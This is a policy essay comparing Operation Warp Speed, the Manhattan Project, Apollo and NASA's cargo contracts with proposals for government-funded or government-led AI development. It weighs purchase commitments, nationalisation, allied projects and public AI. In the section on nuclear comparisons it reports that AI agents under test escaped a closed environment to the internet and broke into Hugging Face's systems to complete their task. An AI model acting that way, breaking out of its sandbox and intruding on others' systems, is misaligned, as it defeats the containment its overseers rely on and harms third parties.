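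D'Souza and colleagues also explain why the government did not simply offer everyone Pfizer's terms. With a single firm, a grant and a reward can cost the government the same on average, as in the invented example earlier. That changes once the government wants several firms with different chances of success. In their example, two vaccines each cost $1 billion to develop, and one has a 50% chance while the other has a 10% chance. The weaker firm will take part only for a reward of at least $10 billion. If the government must offer both firms the same reward, it expects to pay

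(0.5 + 0.1) × $10 billion = $6 billion.

Paying both firms' costs would take $2 billion. The extra $4 billion all goes to the stronger firm, which would have taken part for a $2 billion reward. So a government that wants to include long shots has good reason to pay their costs. It still needs to offer some reward for success, because a firm with all its costs covered may overstate them or spend the money on a pet project. Other economists the paper cites suggest that the government pay about 85% of costs upfront and make the remaining 15% depend on success.

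### What it achieved and what it cost

The FDA authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, and the first Americans outside the trials received a dose on 14 December, seven months after the launch. In the trials, people who received the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine fell ill with COVID-19 about 95% less often than people who received a placebo. The FDA eventually authorised four of the six candidates.

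Production was slower. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had agreed to deliver by the end of March. GAO blamed a shortage of suitable factories, trained workers and materials. Some items that used to arrive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks.

D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines the programme funded prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital stays in the United States in their first ten months. But some of those vaccines would have existed without the programme. Pfizer, for example, did not need help with its research. A fairer measure of the programme is the value of having the doses sooner. The paper also cites an estimate that bringing the programme's manufacturing capacity forward by three months reduced the pandemic's harm to the United States by $390 billion. The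 three months are an assumption, but even one month would have been worth several times what the programme cost.

The programme's exact cost is uncertain. The agencies had obligated about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The most commonly cited total is $18 billion, roughly the sum of the contracts in the table, but officials who worked on the programme have put it at $26 billion to $30 billion.

*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces US public money for the messenger RNA vaccines from 1985 to March 2022 and finds at least $31.9 billion in 2022 dollars. Of that, $29.2 billion bought about 2 billion doses, half of them for donation abroad; $2.2 billion paid for clinical trials; and $108 million went to manufacturing and basic science during the pandemic. Only $337 million was spent before the pandemic. Pfizer and BioNTech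 received $20.4 billion and Moderna $10.8 billion. The total cannot be compared directly with the $18 billion because it includes spending well after Operation Warp Speed ended and excludes the four vaccines that used other technologies.

The $337 million is a minimum because it includes only the 34 grants that bore directly on the vaccines. It leaves out another 603, worth $5.9 billion, that were indirectly related. The researchers found the grants by listing 205 scientists who had worked on the key inventions and searching government records for their funding. The 34 grants paid for some of the work that made the vaccines possible, such as an earlier Moderna vaccine against Zika. Operation Warp Speed could move so quickly because scientists had already done much of the slow research.

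The programme's record on COVID-19 tests and treatments was more mixed. Officials backed several candidates, supported early manufacturing and coordinated trials much as they did for vaccines, but with less money and looser management. Antibody treatments reached patients, but many stopped working as the virus evolved. D'Souza and colleagues think it is too early to judge these efforts, but the results so far suggest that the method alone does not guarantee a result like the vaccines'.

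### The proposals for AI

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, argues for an AI version of the vaccine program in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He worries about China, where he says the government itself directs AI research. In the United States, he says, the few private laboratories that lead the field have little experience keeping out foreign spies, do not coordinate with each other, and are vague about what they are trying to build.

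Laye wants the government to define the goal and set the tests for reaching it. It would also fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power, protect AI companies from spies and form partnerships with allies. He does not want a new Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. He cites a workshop of six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts, who doubted that the government could manage AI development directly when most leading researchers work for private companies. He is certain that his plan would produce an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold within a year, but does not explain how he arrived at that estimate.

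His plan leaves out purchase commitments, which made up most of the spending on vaccines. It also gives the government a larger role in security than Operation Warp Speed did.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the incoming president, goes further and calls for several simultaneous "moonshot" programmes to acquire AGI systems for national security. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The Project is a think tank that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded to study technological competition with China. It argues that the country can support more than one attempt because AGI depends on more than hardware, and that several different attempts make success more likely. Operation Warp Speed's officials reasoned the same way about vaccines.

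The most detailed proposal is for a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington. The think tank expects military engineers and quick permits to speed up construction, and the location to give agencies easy access to the machines. The president's AI adviser would oversee the project, and a general would run it, as Perna did for vaccine logistics. The think tank also suggests a six-month steering committee of scientists and technologists who would report to the president, and an infrastructure bank that could lend to AI projects, guarantee their loans or buy shares in them.

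The Special Competitive Studies Project supports its case with comparisons to China, which generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022 and has two national institutes openly pursuing AGI. The largest US effort it identifies is a $2 billion military research campaign announced in 2018. The United States has since started the Genesis Mission, a science programme that does not aim at AGI. Another of the memo's figures weakens the case for public money, since US private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023.

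### Knowing when it works

Before the vaccine trials began, the companies and the FDA had agreed to measure success by comparing how many people fell ill in the vaccinated and placebo groups. So the government could promise a price per dose and wait for the result, without having to understand each vaccine or check how hard a company had worked.

A promise to buy AGI would have no such test. Laye admits that the term is hard to define and has no universally accepted benchmarks. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the even broader phrase "powerful AI". The Special Competitive Studies Project expected the "next level" of AGI in 2025, using a scale from one research paper. A company and an agency could easily disagree about whether a model had reached that level, especially with billions of dollars at stake. If the company were the judge, it could declare success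 early, but an agency acting as judge could refuse to pay, which would bring back the hold-up problem.

The agency could avoid the argument by writing required test scores into the contract, but a company can train its model to do well on particular tests. A vaccine maker has no comparable way to prepare thousands of trial volunteers to produce a good result. Officials could keep the questions secret, which would help, but a general system must also handle work the tests don't cover, and that would still be difficult to show from test scores.

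Without a clear test, the government ends up paying for effort. D'Souza and colleagues point out that rewards for success may be impossible when nobody can describe the product in advance. An AI version of the programme would then have grants but no purchase commitments, and companies would have much weaker incentives to deliver. Azar told Statecraft that he and his colleagues had started planning Operation Warp Speed partly because of a grant that gave a drug company half a billion dollars without any terms on price, quantity or delivery dates.

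Clear goals can also be misremembered. HHS's January 2021 deadline applied only to the first doses, but Robertson and Wu describe the goal as distributing all 300 million doses by January, and the Institute for Progress describes it as distributing at least one vaccine across the country by the end of 2020. The programme met the deadline as HHS worded it but missed Robertson and Wu's version by a wide margin. An AI programme's goal would be much harder to write down, so its managers would have more room to redefine it once they knew what they had achieved.

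### When the model is worth using

The Institute for Progress admires Operation Warp Speed but warns that its model would fail a cost-benefit test for most problems. It recommends the model where the government can state exactly what it wants, companies can deliver it without a major scientific breakthrough, and the market gives them too little reason to produce something that would benefit the public. It also attributes much of the programme's speed to the emergency.

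General AI does not meet the condition of having a clear goal, for the reasons above. The Institute for Progress similarly argues that nobody could have specified in advance what consumers would want from smartphones.

Whether AI meets the condition about breakthroughs depends on the target. Azar described Operation Warp Speed as a matter of "execution", not discovery. Scientists knew that people recovered from COVID-19, so they had good reason to believe a vaccine could work. D'Souza and colleagues put messenger RNA vaccines at about 6 or 7 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness just before the pandemic. They contrast two crash programmes from the 1940s. A wartime commission produced the first licensed US flu vaccine in under two years because scientists had been working on one since the 1930s. A similar effort on anthrax failed because scientists understood the disease too poorly.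 Building a somewhat better version of an existing AI model looks more like the flu vaccine. A system that can do almost any intellectual work might need only more of the same methods, or it might need discoveries that can't be scheduled. Laye's forecast of one year makes sense only if no such discovery is necessary.

AI does not meet the condition about weak markets. The US government paid at most about $40 for a course of COVID-19 vaccine, while one estimate that D'Souza and colleagues cite puts the value to the world of capacity for one extra course at $5,800. Companies could not have charged anything close to that, so without public money they would have built too few factories, too late. AI developers are already racing to build data centres before they know what their next models will be able to do, whereas the government had to pay vaccine makers to invest that early. Large US technology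 companies planned to spend $600 billion or more on data centres in 2026, about 20 times the highest estimate of Operation Warp Speed's total cost.

D'Souza and colleagues reject a full mission for Alzheimer's disease partly because a cure would make its inventor enormously rich, so companies already have every reason to look for one. Hoyt, one of those colleagues, said in Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024) that a mission can be useful when a problem is urgent and ordinary markets cannot solve it. Azar thinks the government should leave a product alone if it would be developed anyway, because officials "will only get in the way of it".

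Vaccines and AI also differ in how they affect people who don't use them. A vaccine that slows the spread of a disease protects people who never take it. AI can help people who never use it, for instance through scientific discoveries, but it can also harm them if criminals misuse it or it fails in an important system. Speed was almost always good in a pandemic that was costing the country an estimated $26 billion a day. For AI, a government would first have to decide that the benefits of developing it sooner outweigh the risks of having less time to prepare.

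Supporters' strongest argument is urgency. D'Souza and colleagues count races against rival countries as urgent, and officials modelled Operation Warp Speed on one such race, the Manhattan Project. If the first country to build AGI gained a lasting military advantage, even a few months' delay could be very damaging. But the Special Competitive Studies Project does not estimate that damage. The vaccine economists could justify paying for factories that might never be used because they had estimated the cost of each day of delay. Without a similar estimate for AI, it is hard to tell whether such spending would be a sensible precaution or a waste.

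Emergencies also end. Slaoui left in February 2021, and D'Souza and colleagues write that the programme soon went back to ordinary bureaucracy. Azar recalled failing to get $7.1 billion from Congress for pandemic flu in about 2005, when there was no crisis. A competition with China could last for decades, and officials cannot ask people to work for decades as they did in 2020.

### Narrower targets

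To avoid the problem of defining AGI, Laye proposes a narrower target. He borrows it from the forecasting workshop, which called it AIR-10, an AI researcher that could compress ten years of AI progress into one. The government would set the definition and the tests. This is an improvement because AI research is one kind of work, and evaluators can examine it much more closely than intelligence in general.

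AIR-10 is still harder to measure than a vaccine's effect. To know that progress is ten times faster, evaluators need to know how fast it would have been without the system. A vaccine trial has a placebo group for this comparison, but nobody can run a second AI industry without the system. Evaluators could give the same research tasks to teams with and without it and compare how long each took. The field as a whole may not speed up by the same amount, though, since a team that writes code ten times faster may still have to wait for its experiments to run. Another problem is that AI companies already want faster AI research for their own sake, so a government that paid for it might only be paying them to do what they had already planned.

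The vaccine model would be better used for things that officials can test and that companies have too little reason to provide. Protecting model weights is a good candidate. Both Laye and the Special Competitive Studies Project worry about foreign theft. A company loses money if spies steal its weights, but its country may lose much more, so the company will probably spend less on security than would be best for the country.

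Officials could turn this into a test. They could hire skilled attackers to spend six months trying to steal a dummy file from a company's servers, and pay the company if the attackers failed. If better security would cost $400 million, and the company thought it had an even chance of passing and saw no other benefit in the work, it would need a reward of more than $800 million. That is more than four times the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements. The government could reduce the reward needed by paying some of the costs upfront, as it did for Moderna.

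The reasoning for backing several vaccines may also apply to AI. D'Souza and colleagues draw on a theory that researchers crowd into the most promising approaches and neglect others worth trying. They suggest using public money to fund neglected approaches in Alzheimer's research, even though the disease does not justify a full mission. In AI, a government could fund methods that the leading companies ignore. This would fit Laye's idea of funding public laboratories and start-ups better than another large cluster running the usual methods would. SPRIND's contest for new European developers takes this approach on a small scale, with €125 million.

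D'Souza and colleagues distinguish missions that invent something from missions that build a known technology on a large scale, such as the interstate highways. Building much of the proposed cluster near Washington would be the second kind. Officials can easily check whether a data centre exists, how much power it draws and when it opened, and quick permits on a military base might save time that more money could not. But officials could not judge from the construction whether the models trained there were any good, so the programme could fail even if the general in charge finished on schedule.

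## The case for a single government-led project

Operation Warp Speed let companies run their own research and keep ownership of their vaccines. Some people want governments to go further with AI and direct its development, because they think a handful of executives should not make decisions this important. Their proposals range from a crash programme backed by the Pentagon to a European laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. Supporters usually cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as precedents.

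### How the Manhattan Project and Apollo worked

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. The government owned the plants, and private companies and universities operated them under contract. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs.

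DuPont charged the Manhattan Project its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any patents from the work. Senators had accused the company in the 1930s of profiteering from the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid another such accusation. Other contractors took normal fees. The government carried all the financial risk and owned everything the project produced, while the firms supplied engineers and managers that the army did not have.

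The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed around 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. About 4% of the money went to Los Alamos, and most of the rest paid for factories to enrich uranium and make plutonium. Leslie Groves, who directed the project, did not know which process would work, so he built plants for three methods of enriching uranium while DuPont made plutonium. In July 1944 scientists at Los Alamos concluded that their first design for a plutonium bomb would fail, and they reorganised most of the laboratory around a different one.

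Apollo relied more on industry. NASA, a civilian agency, set the overall design and made the parts work together, while companies built nearly all the hardware. Boeing made the first stage of the moon rocket, North American Aviation the capsule and Grumman the lander. Between 80% and 90% of NASA's budget in the 1960s went to contractors. The programme cost about $25 billion, and around 400,000 people worked on it at its peak, fewer than a tenth of them NASA employees. NASA kept enough engineers of its own to judge the contractors' work. Congress also approved the money in public, whereas wartime officials hid the Manhattan Project's budget from most of Congress.

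The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, about a fifth of what large US technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026. Neither project had to absorb an existing industry, because no company was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942 or fly people to the moon in 1961. A government AI project would start behind several companies that already have the staff and computers.

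### American proposals

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes this as a sign of where US policy might go. The specific measures were milder than the name suggests. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI goods its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The Manhattan Project had a similar claim on scarce materials, but the government owned its plants, while the Commission's measures would let companies keep theirs.

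Officials have since invoked the Manhattan Project more than they have followed its model. The executive order that created the Genesis Mission compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the programme is a scientific platform built around the government's national laboratories. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in the student publication Hamiltonian Journal, argues that the Genesis Mission has no means of coordinating private companies' work, and proposes adding a National AGI Consortium with a company majority on its board. The consortium would arrange electricity and computing and pay for shared research on subjects such as testing, but it could not develop an AGI product of its own. It would be modelled on SEMATECH, a chip consortium founded in 1987, in which fourteen American firms paid half of a $200 million annual budget and the Pentagon paid the other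 half. This would be an ordinary public-private partnership, with the government sharing the costs and the companies setting the direction.

Ackerman (2026) makes a more radical proposal, which is to nationalize the AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, his column for the news site Zeteo, attacks a draft law that Anthropic has been promoting in Congress. As he reads it, regulators could block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. He also cites a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and he thinks people who believe this and keep building AI should not control it.

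Some readers saw the column as a call to bail out the industry, partly because France paid large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which Operation Warp Speed used to get priority for its orders.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the AI companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars. Anthropic alone could be worth nearly $1 trillion once it lists its shares, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026). Seizing the companies without payment would conflict with the US Constitution, which requires just compensation when the government takes private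 property. President Truman tried to seize steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's approval, and the Supreme Court stopped him in 1952. Belfield adds that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, and much of that value rests on their AI prospects. Confiscating the companies would therefore hurt millions of people's savings.

### Projects shared between countries

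Belfield, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, explores a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. He compares it most closely to the F-35 fighter programme, which Lockheed Martin leads and allies including Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands help fund. Countries that pay more get earlier deliveries, more of the technology and better access to subcontracts. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

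The partnership would start with a pilot. Companies have usually ordered the current generation of AI chips already, so the member governments would commit to buying the next generation before it existed. They would build a cluster of those chips, probably in the United States and protected by American security agencies, and train one frontier model on it. Members could then use the model remotely, or licensed bodies in each country could receive the weights under supervision, much as power stations receive uranium from a central enrichment plant. If the pilot worked, the members would pay for larger clusters and bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might give the partnership priority at first and eventually sell only to it.

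Belfield ranks this partnership against a company's project and a single country's on seven properties.

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race with rivals | Allied | Private | National |
| Keeping the peace | Allied | Private | National |
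| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The ranks are his own judgement, and he does not think the debate is settled. With 1 as best and 3 as worst, the allied project's ranks add up to 10 and those of the other two options to 16 each. Adding the ranks treats every property as equally important, which is too simple, but the totals show that even a supporter of public direction does not rate a purely national project clearly above leaving the companies alone. The national project would be better guarded, but in his view it would be more likely to start a conflict or fall into the wrong hands at home.

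His case also depends on cost. In 2024 he expected that by 2030 the data centre for a leading training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to put even the largest firms at risk if the investment failed. The companies have found the money so far, so this argument for pooling resources under a government applies only if they run short.

European countries have a better reason to pool money, since none of them has a company of that size. CERN gave them particle accelerators that no single country could easily have paid for, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has proposed a CERN for AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) describes how it might work. Programme directors would pay outside teams to pursue risky ideas, as the US military research agency DARPA does, while permanent staff would do the sensitive work of combining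 the results into large systems. Member countries would keep control through a board of their representatives, advised by two independent expert boards. The EU and its neighbours would join first, along with trusted partners such as Britain and Canada.

The think tank estimates that the plan would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The European Future AI Initiative has announced a little over €1 billion for its first phase, about a thirtieth of that estimate.

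Belfield identifies a weakness in the comparison with CERN. Rival states can share a particle accelerator because its results have few military uses, but they could not share a frontier AI laboratory so easily, and spies would have a strong motive to join. The Centre for Future Generations proposes giving newer members a lower tier of access, which would protect the technology but give up some of the openness that made CERN attractive.

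In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership that includes neither the United States nor China. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing, China 15% and the EU 5%. Other countries therefore have to choose between relying on foreign models, which the owners can withdraw, and using less AI than their rivals. Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026 after the US export restrictions, which showed how suddenly access can end.

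They project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $500 million in 2025, and that the machines for it will cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, but finding the staff would be harder. They note that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who left home decades ago and built their careers in California, so it is a better guide to how many researchers a new laboratory might approach than to how many would join.

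### Public AI beside private AI

Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the US government to own and run some AI without taking anything away from private companies. Their paper, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, proposes public data centres, public data collections and models that government staff train on public machines. They would also regulate the private industry somewhat like a utility, with rules to protect competition and stop the largest firms from abusing their position. They reject the idea that the country can only beat China by letting a few large companies do as they like.

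Sitaraman and Pascal particularly emphasize hiring. Federal agencies have contracted out technical work for years, and the two blame this for high prices, failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website, and the government's loss of expertise. An agency that trains its own models would employ people who know what a model should cost and can tell when a supplier is exaggerating. NASA's engineers played this role in Apollo. The agency would benefit even without the best model in the world, so this proposal could work at a small fraction of Belfield's budget.

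The existing American scheme of this kind, the National AI Research Resource, helps researchers get computing and data. Sitaraman and Pascal consider it too small and not truly public. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, looks instead to the Human Genome Project of 1990 to 2003, which published its data as it went while a private rival, Celera, raced it to produce a draft. Open publication suited a map of human genes, but it would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a weapon. A public laboratory that kept such models to itself would be harder to distinguish from the companies.

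Public AI of this sort would give citizens and officials an alternative, but only a project that replaced the companies' own projects could stop them racing one another.

### What one project could do better

Belfield's first argument is about legitimacy. He argues that advanced AI could change society so much that the changes require democratic consent, which a company cannot get from its customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it might be better for a government project to build AGI, though he did not expect one soon, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

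Public ownership does not guarantee consent. Congress could vote for an AI programme each year, as it did for Apollo, or a president could run one with almost nobody else knowing. Belfield's partnership would bring in several elected governments, but he expects the US government to make the decisions and only consult the others. An ally that disagreed could complain or leave, but leaving would be a poor remedy if it had stopped developing its own models. The leader could also expel a member, as the United States did in 2019 when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system.

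Security is a stronger argument for a single government-led project. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, divides protection for model weights into five levels. The third should stop criminal gangs, and only the top two are meant to withstand a determined state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even the third level. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep out determined states without government help.

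To reach those levels, laboratory staff might have to disclose their finances, ask permission to travel, leave their phones at the door and work in windowless rooms. A company that imposed these rules alone would lose people to competitors and fall behind. It might also break the law, because US employers generally cannot refuse to hire non-citizens unless the government requires it. A government project could impose the rules on everyone at once, but so could a regulation that left the companies in private hands. A single project would also put all the secrets in one place. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos with a British passport, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb despite the army's security.

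Ending the race between companies is the benefit most plausibly unique to a single project. Belfield argues that firms under pressure from investors and running short of cash will release models too soon, because much of any harm falls on other people. In a hypothetical example, three more months of testing would prevent $8 billion of harm to the public but cost a company $5 billion in sales if its rival did not also wait, so neither company waits. If one public project ran both laboratories, waiting would only delay the sales, and the harm to the public would be the project's concern.

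A single project works only if nobody else is training comparable models. In one method Hastings-Woodhouse describes, the president uses the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that private companies can't train frontier models. She notes that the legality is disputed. Ferguson distinguishes the race among about five American companies from the race between the United States and China. A national project would end the first and might speed up the second, since a government that feared being overtaken would have the same reason as a company to cut testing.

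### Concentrated power

A project without rivals would not have to cut corners to beat them, but nobody outside it could match what it built. Belfield ranks the national project worst on misuse for this reason. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks that states will take control of frontier AI whatever anyone prefers, and worries that this control will go to intelligence agencies or erratic political appointees. A government already has police and courts, and combining them with frontier models could be more dangerous than a company's control of the models alone, even if voters chose the government.

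Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a US project is a good idea, but proposes ways to limit the damage if one happens. Congress would create a board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval before training a new model or giving an existing one more freedom. A team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Staff could object through a representative who kept their names secret, and complaints would have to be resolved as well as recorded. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that cut the average time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

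These are serious safeguards, but the board is the only one with the power to stop the project, and its independence depends on details such as whether the president can dismiss its members. Belfield relies instead on having many participants, because it is harder for one leader to order something reckless in secret when several allies and companies have to take part. That protects against a rash decision by Washington more than against a bad decision that all the members support.

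### Provoking rival states

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against AI risks, responded to the Commission's 2024 proposal by calling an AGI race a "suicide race." The remark appears in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article that also recounts an argument by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would face sabotage from its rivals, including attacks on data centres. Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which called for AGI moonshots two months before that argument appeared, so people in the same circle have both called for such projects and warned of the dangers of openly seeking a monopoly.

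Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with the present light regulation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for decades. In their ratings, the national project lowers the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists from high to low, because fewer copies of dangerous models would circulate. It raises the risks of war and of a permanent bad regime from medium to high. The risk of losing control of the AI is high either way. They reject both options and want countries to build the means to halt frontier development together. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists could still read the ratings as an argument for the project.

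Belfield replies that an allied project would frighten China less than an American one, because a surprise attack is hard to plan when allied governments and companies would have to join in. The members would also have to share training schedules and test results with each other, and could pass a censored version to Beijing. This argument plausibly addresses the fear of a sudden attack. But a partnership of nearly every country that makes advanced chips, with the power to deny them to everyone else, could look more threatening to China than a single American laboratory.

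The danger may also depend on a race that American companies have exaggerated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the idea of a race misrepresents China's priorities, and describes how technology firms have used it to seek contracts and resist regulation. The Manhattan Project also began as a race, but an opinion article in Common Dreams points out that the threat of a German bomb had largely disappeared before the Americans finished theirs. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for that reason in 1944, while the rest of the project continued.

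To guard against this danger, Hastings-Woodhouse asks that a project keep the option of giving up. Managers would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage, and either senior officials or technical staff could call an emergency pause. Rules like these can stop a training run, but it would be much harder to stop a programme with tens of thousands of employees and sites in several states, whose senators would have reason to defend it.

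### Losing different approaches to safety

Nobody knows which methods will keep very capable AI under control. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could end the current situation, in which they try different methods, publish some of the results and have a commercial interest in exposing each other's failures.

The Manhattan Project shows that a single organisation can pursue several approaches. Groves funded different ways of producing bomb material at once, and Los Alamos had a second bomb design to fall back on when the first failed. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise recommends a separate team for each safety method the project pursues, with regular meetings and mergers where a method looks promising.

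Manhattan Project engineers could weigh what each uranium plant produced and shut down the worst. Methods for controlling AI are harder to compare because one may pass every available test and still fail later. Managers of a single project would therefore have little evidence for choosing between teams, and might favour the cheapest or the most reassuring. Competing companies make that mistake too, but they are less likely to all make it in the same way.

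### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons finds the Manhattan Project comparison useful on one point, because it draws attention to individuals who hold enormous power alone. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and a chief executive can release a model that may later harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while executives answer to investors. This part of her argument supports public control, though she calls for oversight and regulation of everyone involved, not a state laboratory.

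The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on what the Pentagon calls surety, meaning that weapons stay safe, secure and under control. Armies keep warheads locked up, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Unlike warheads, AI models can also take actions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents inside a closed environment when they found a way out to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. A government laboratory would face the same problem, and army guards would not help with it.

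Belfield's supervised copies of the weights are meant to combine control with wide use by letting a country's companies build on a model without giving them unrestricted possession of it. But every licensed site becomes another place where the weights could be stolen, and a thief can copy weights without removing the original, which is not possible with uranium.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the advantage from AI grows by degrees. The Manhattan Project's success was clear once a bomb exploded in July 1945. An AI project would have no comparable test, so people who wanted to keep its emergency powers could always argue that the next model was the decisive one.

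A crash programme would also need today's researchers to join it. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, notes that foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories and doubts that a "Manhattan Project" for AI could employ them. Refugees from Europe such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe were among the most important scientists on the original project, but they had fled fascism and wanted to build the bomb before Hitler did. An AI researcher from India or China who disliked the security rules could take a well-paid job in another country, perhaps with a rival project.

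## The case for leaving development private, with government as customer

Many people who reject a government project think that companies should own and direct AI development, and that the government should buy finished services as any other large customer does. Companies would raise their own money and lose it if a model failed. The government would influence them mainly through what it agreed to pay for.

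Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues against public ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees a market as a process of discovery, in which firms try different ideas and nobody knows beforehand which will work. He expects markets to stagnate if the government owns AI systems, because officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical methods to develop. He objects to government shareholdings for the same reason. To deal with the harms of AI, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every company.

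A government that leaves AI development to private companies may still need AI for its own work. Buying from competing companies lets officials wait and see which products turn out well. This does much less to protect people who aren't customers, because customers have little reason to punish a company for skipping tests if others suffer the consequences. A regulator is therefore still necessary.

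### NASA's cargo and crew programmes

The best precedent for the customer model comes from NASA. In 2006 the Space Shuttle was nearing retirement, and the agency wanted companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It signed "other transaction" agreements with them, using a power Congress had given it in 1958. Each agreement listed milestones, such as a design review, an engine test or a demonstration flight, and NASA paid a fixed amount for each one the company met. A company that overspent got nothing extra. NASA specified what the vehicle had to do, especially close to the station, and left the design to the company, which owned the result and could sell flights to anyone.

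SpaceX received $396 million from NASA for development and put in roughly $454 million itself. Orbital Sciences received $288 million and put in roughly $590 million. Rocketplane Kistler could have earned $207 million but failed to raise the private money it had promised, and NASA ended that agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million. The payments were not entirely fixed, since NASA later added $118 million of extra milestones for each of the two remaining companies. Because NASA helped to pay for development, this stage was closer to a partnership than to ordinary purchasing.

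NASA bought the deliveries themselves as ordinary purchases, signing fixed-price contracts in December 2008 for 12 SpaceX missions at $1.6 billion ($133 million each) and eight Orbital missions at $1.9 billion (about $238 million each). Both companies later lost a cargo ship, Orbital in 2014 and SpaceX in 2015. Neither accident cut off the station, because NASA could fall back on the other company and on foreign cargo ships.

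In 2011 NASA estimated what it would have cost to develop SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, using a model based on earlier NASA and Air Force projects. The estimate was about $4 billion for the traditional approach and $1.7 billion for a more commercial one. SpaceX had spent about $390 million, including $90 million on a smaller rocket, and NASA checked the figure. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because it sets a rocket that worked against a hypothetical one and leaves out a failed company from the same programme. SpaceX also drew on decades of public research into rocket engines. But these factors would have to be very large to account for a tenfold difference.

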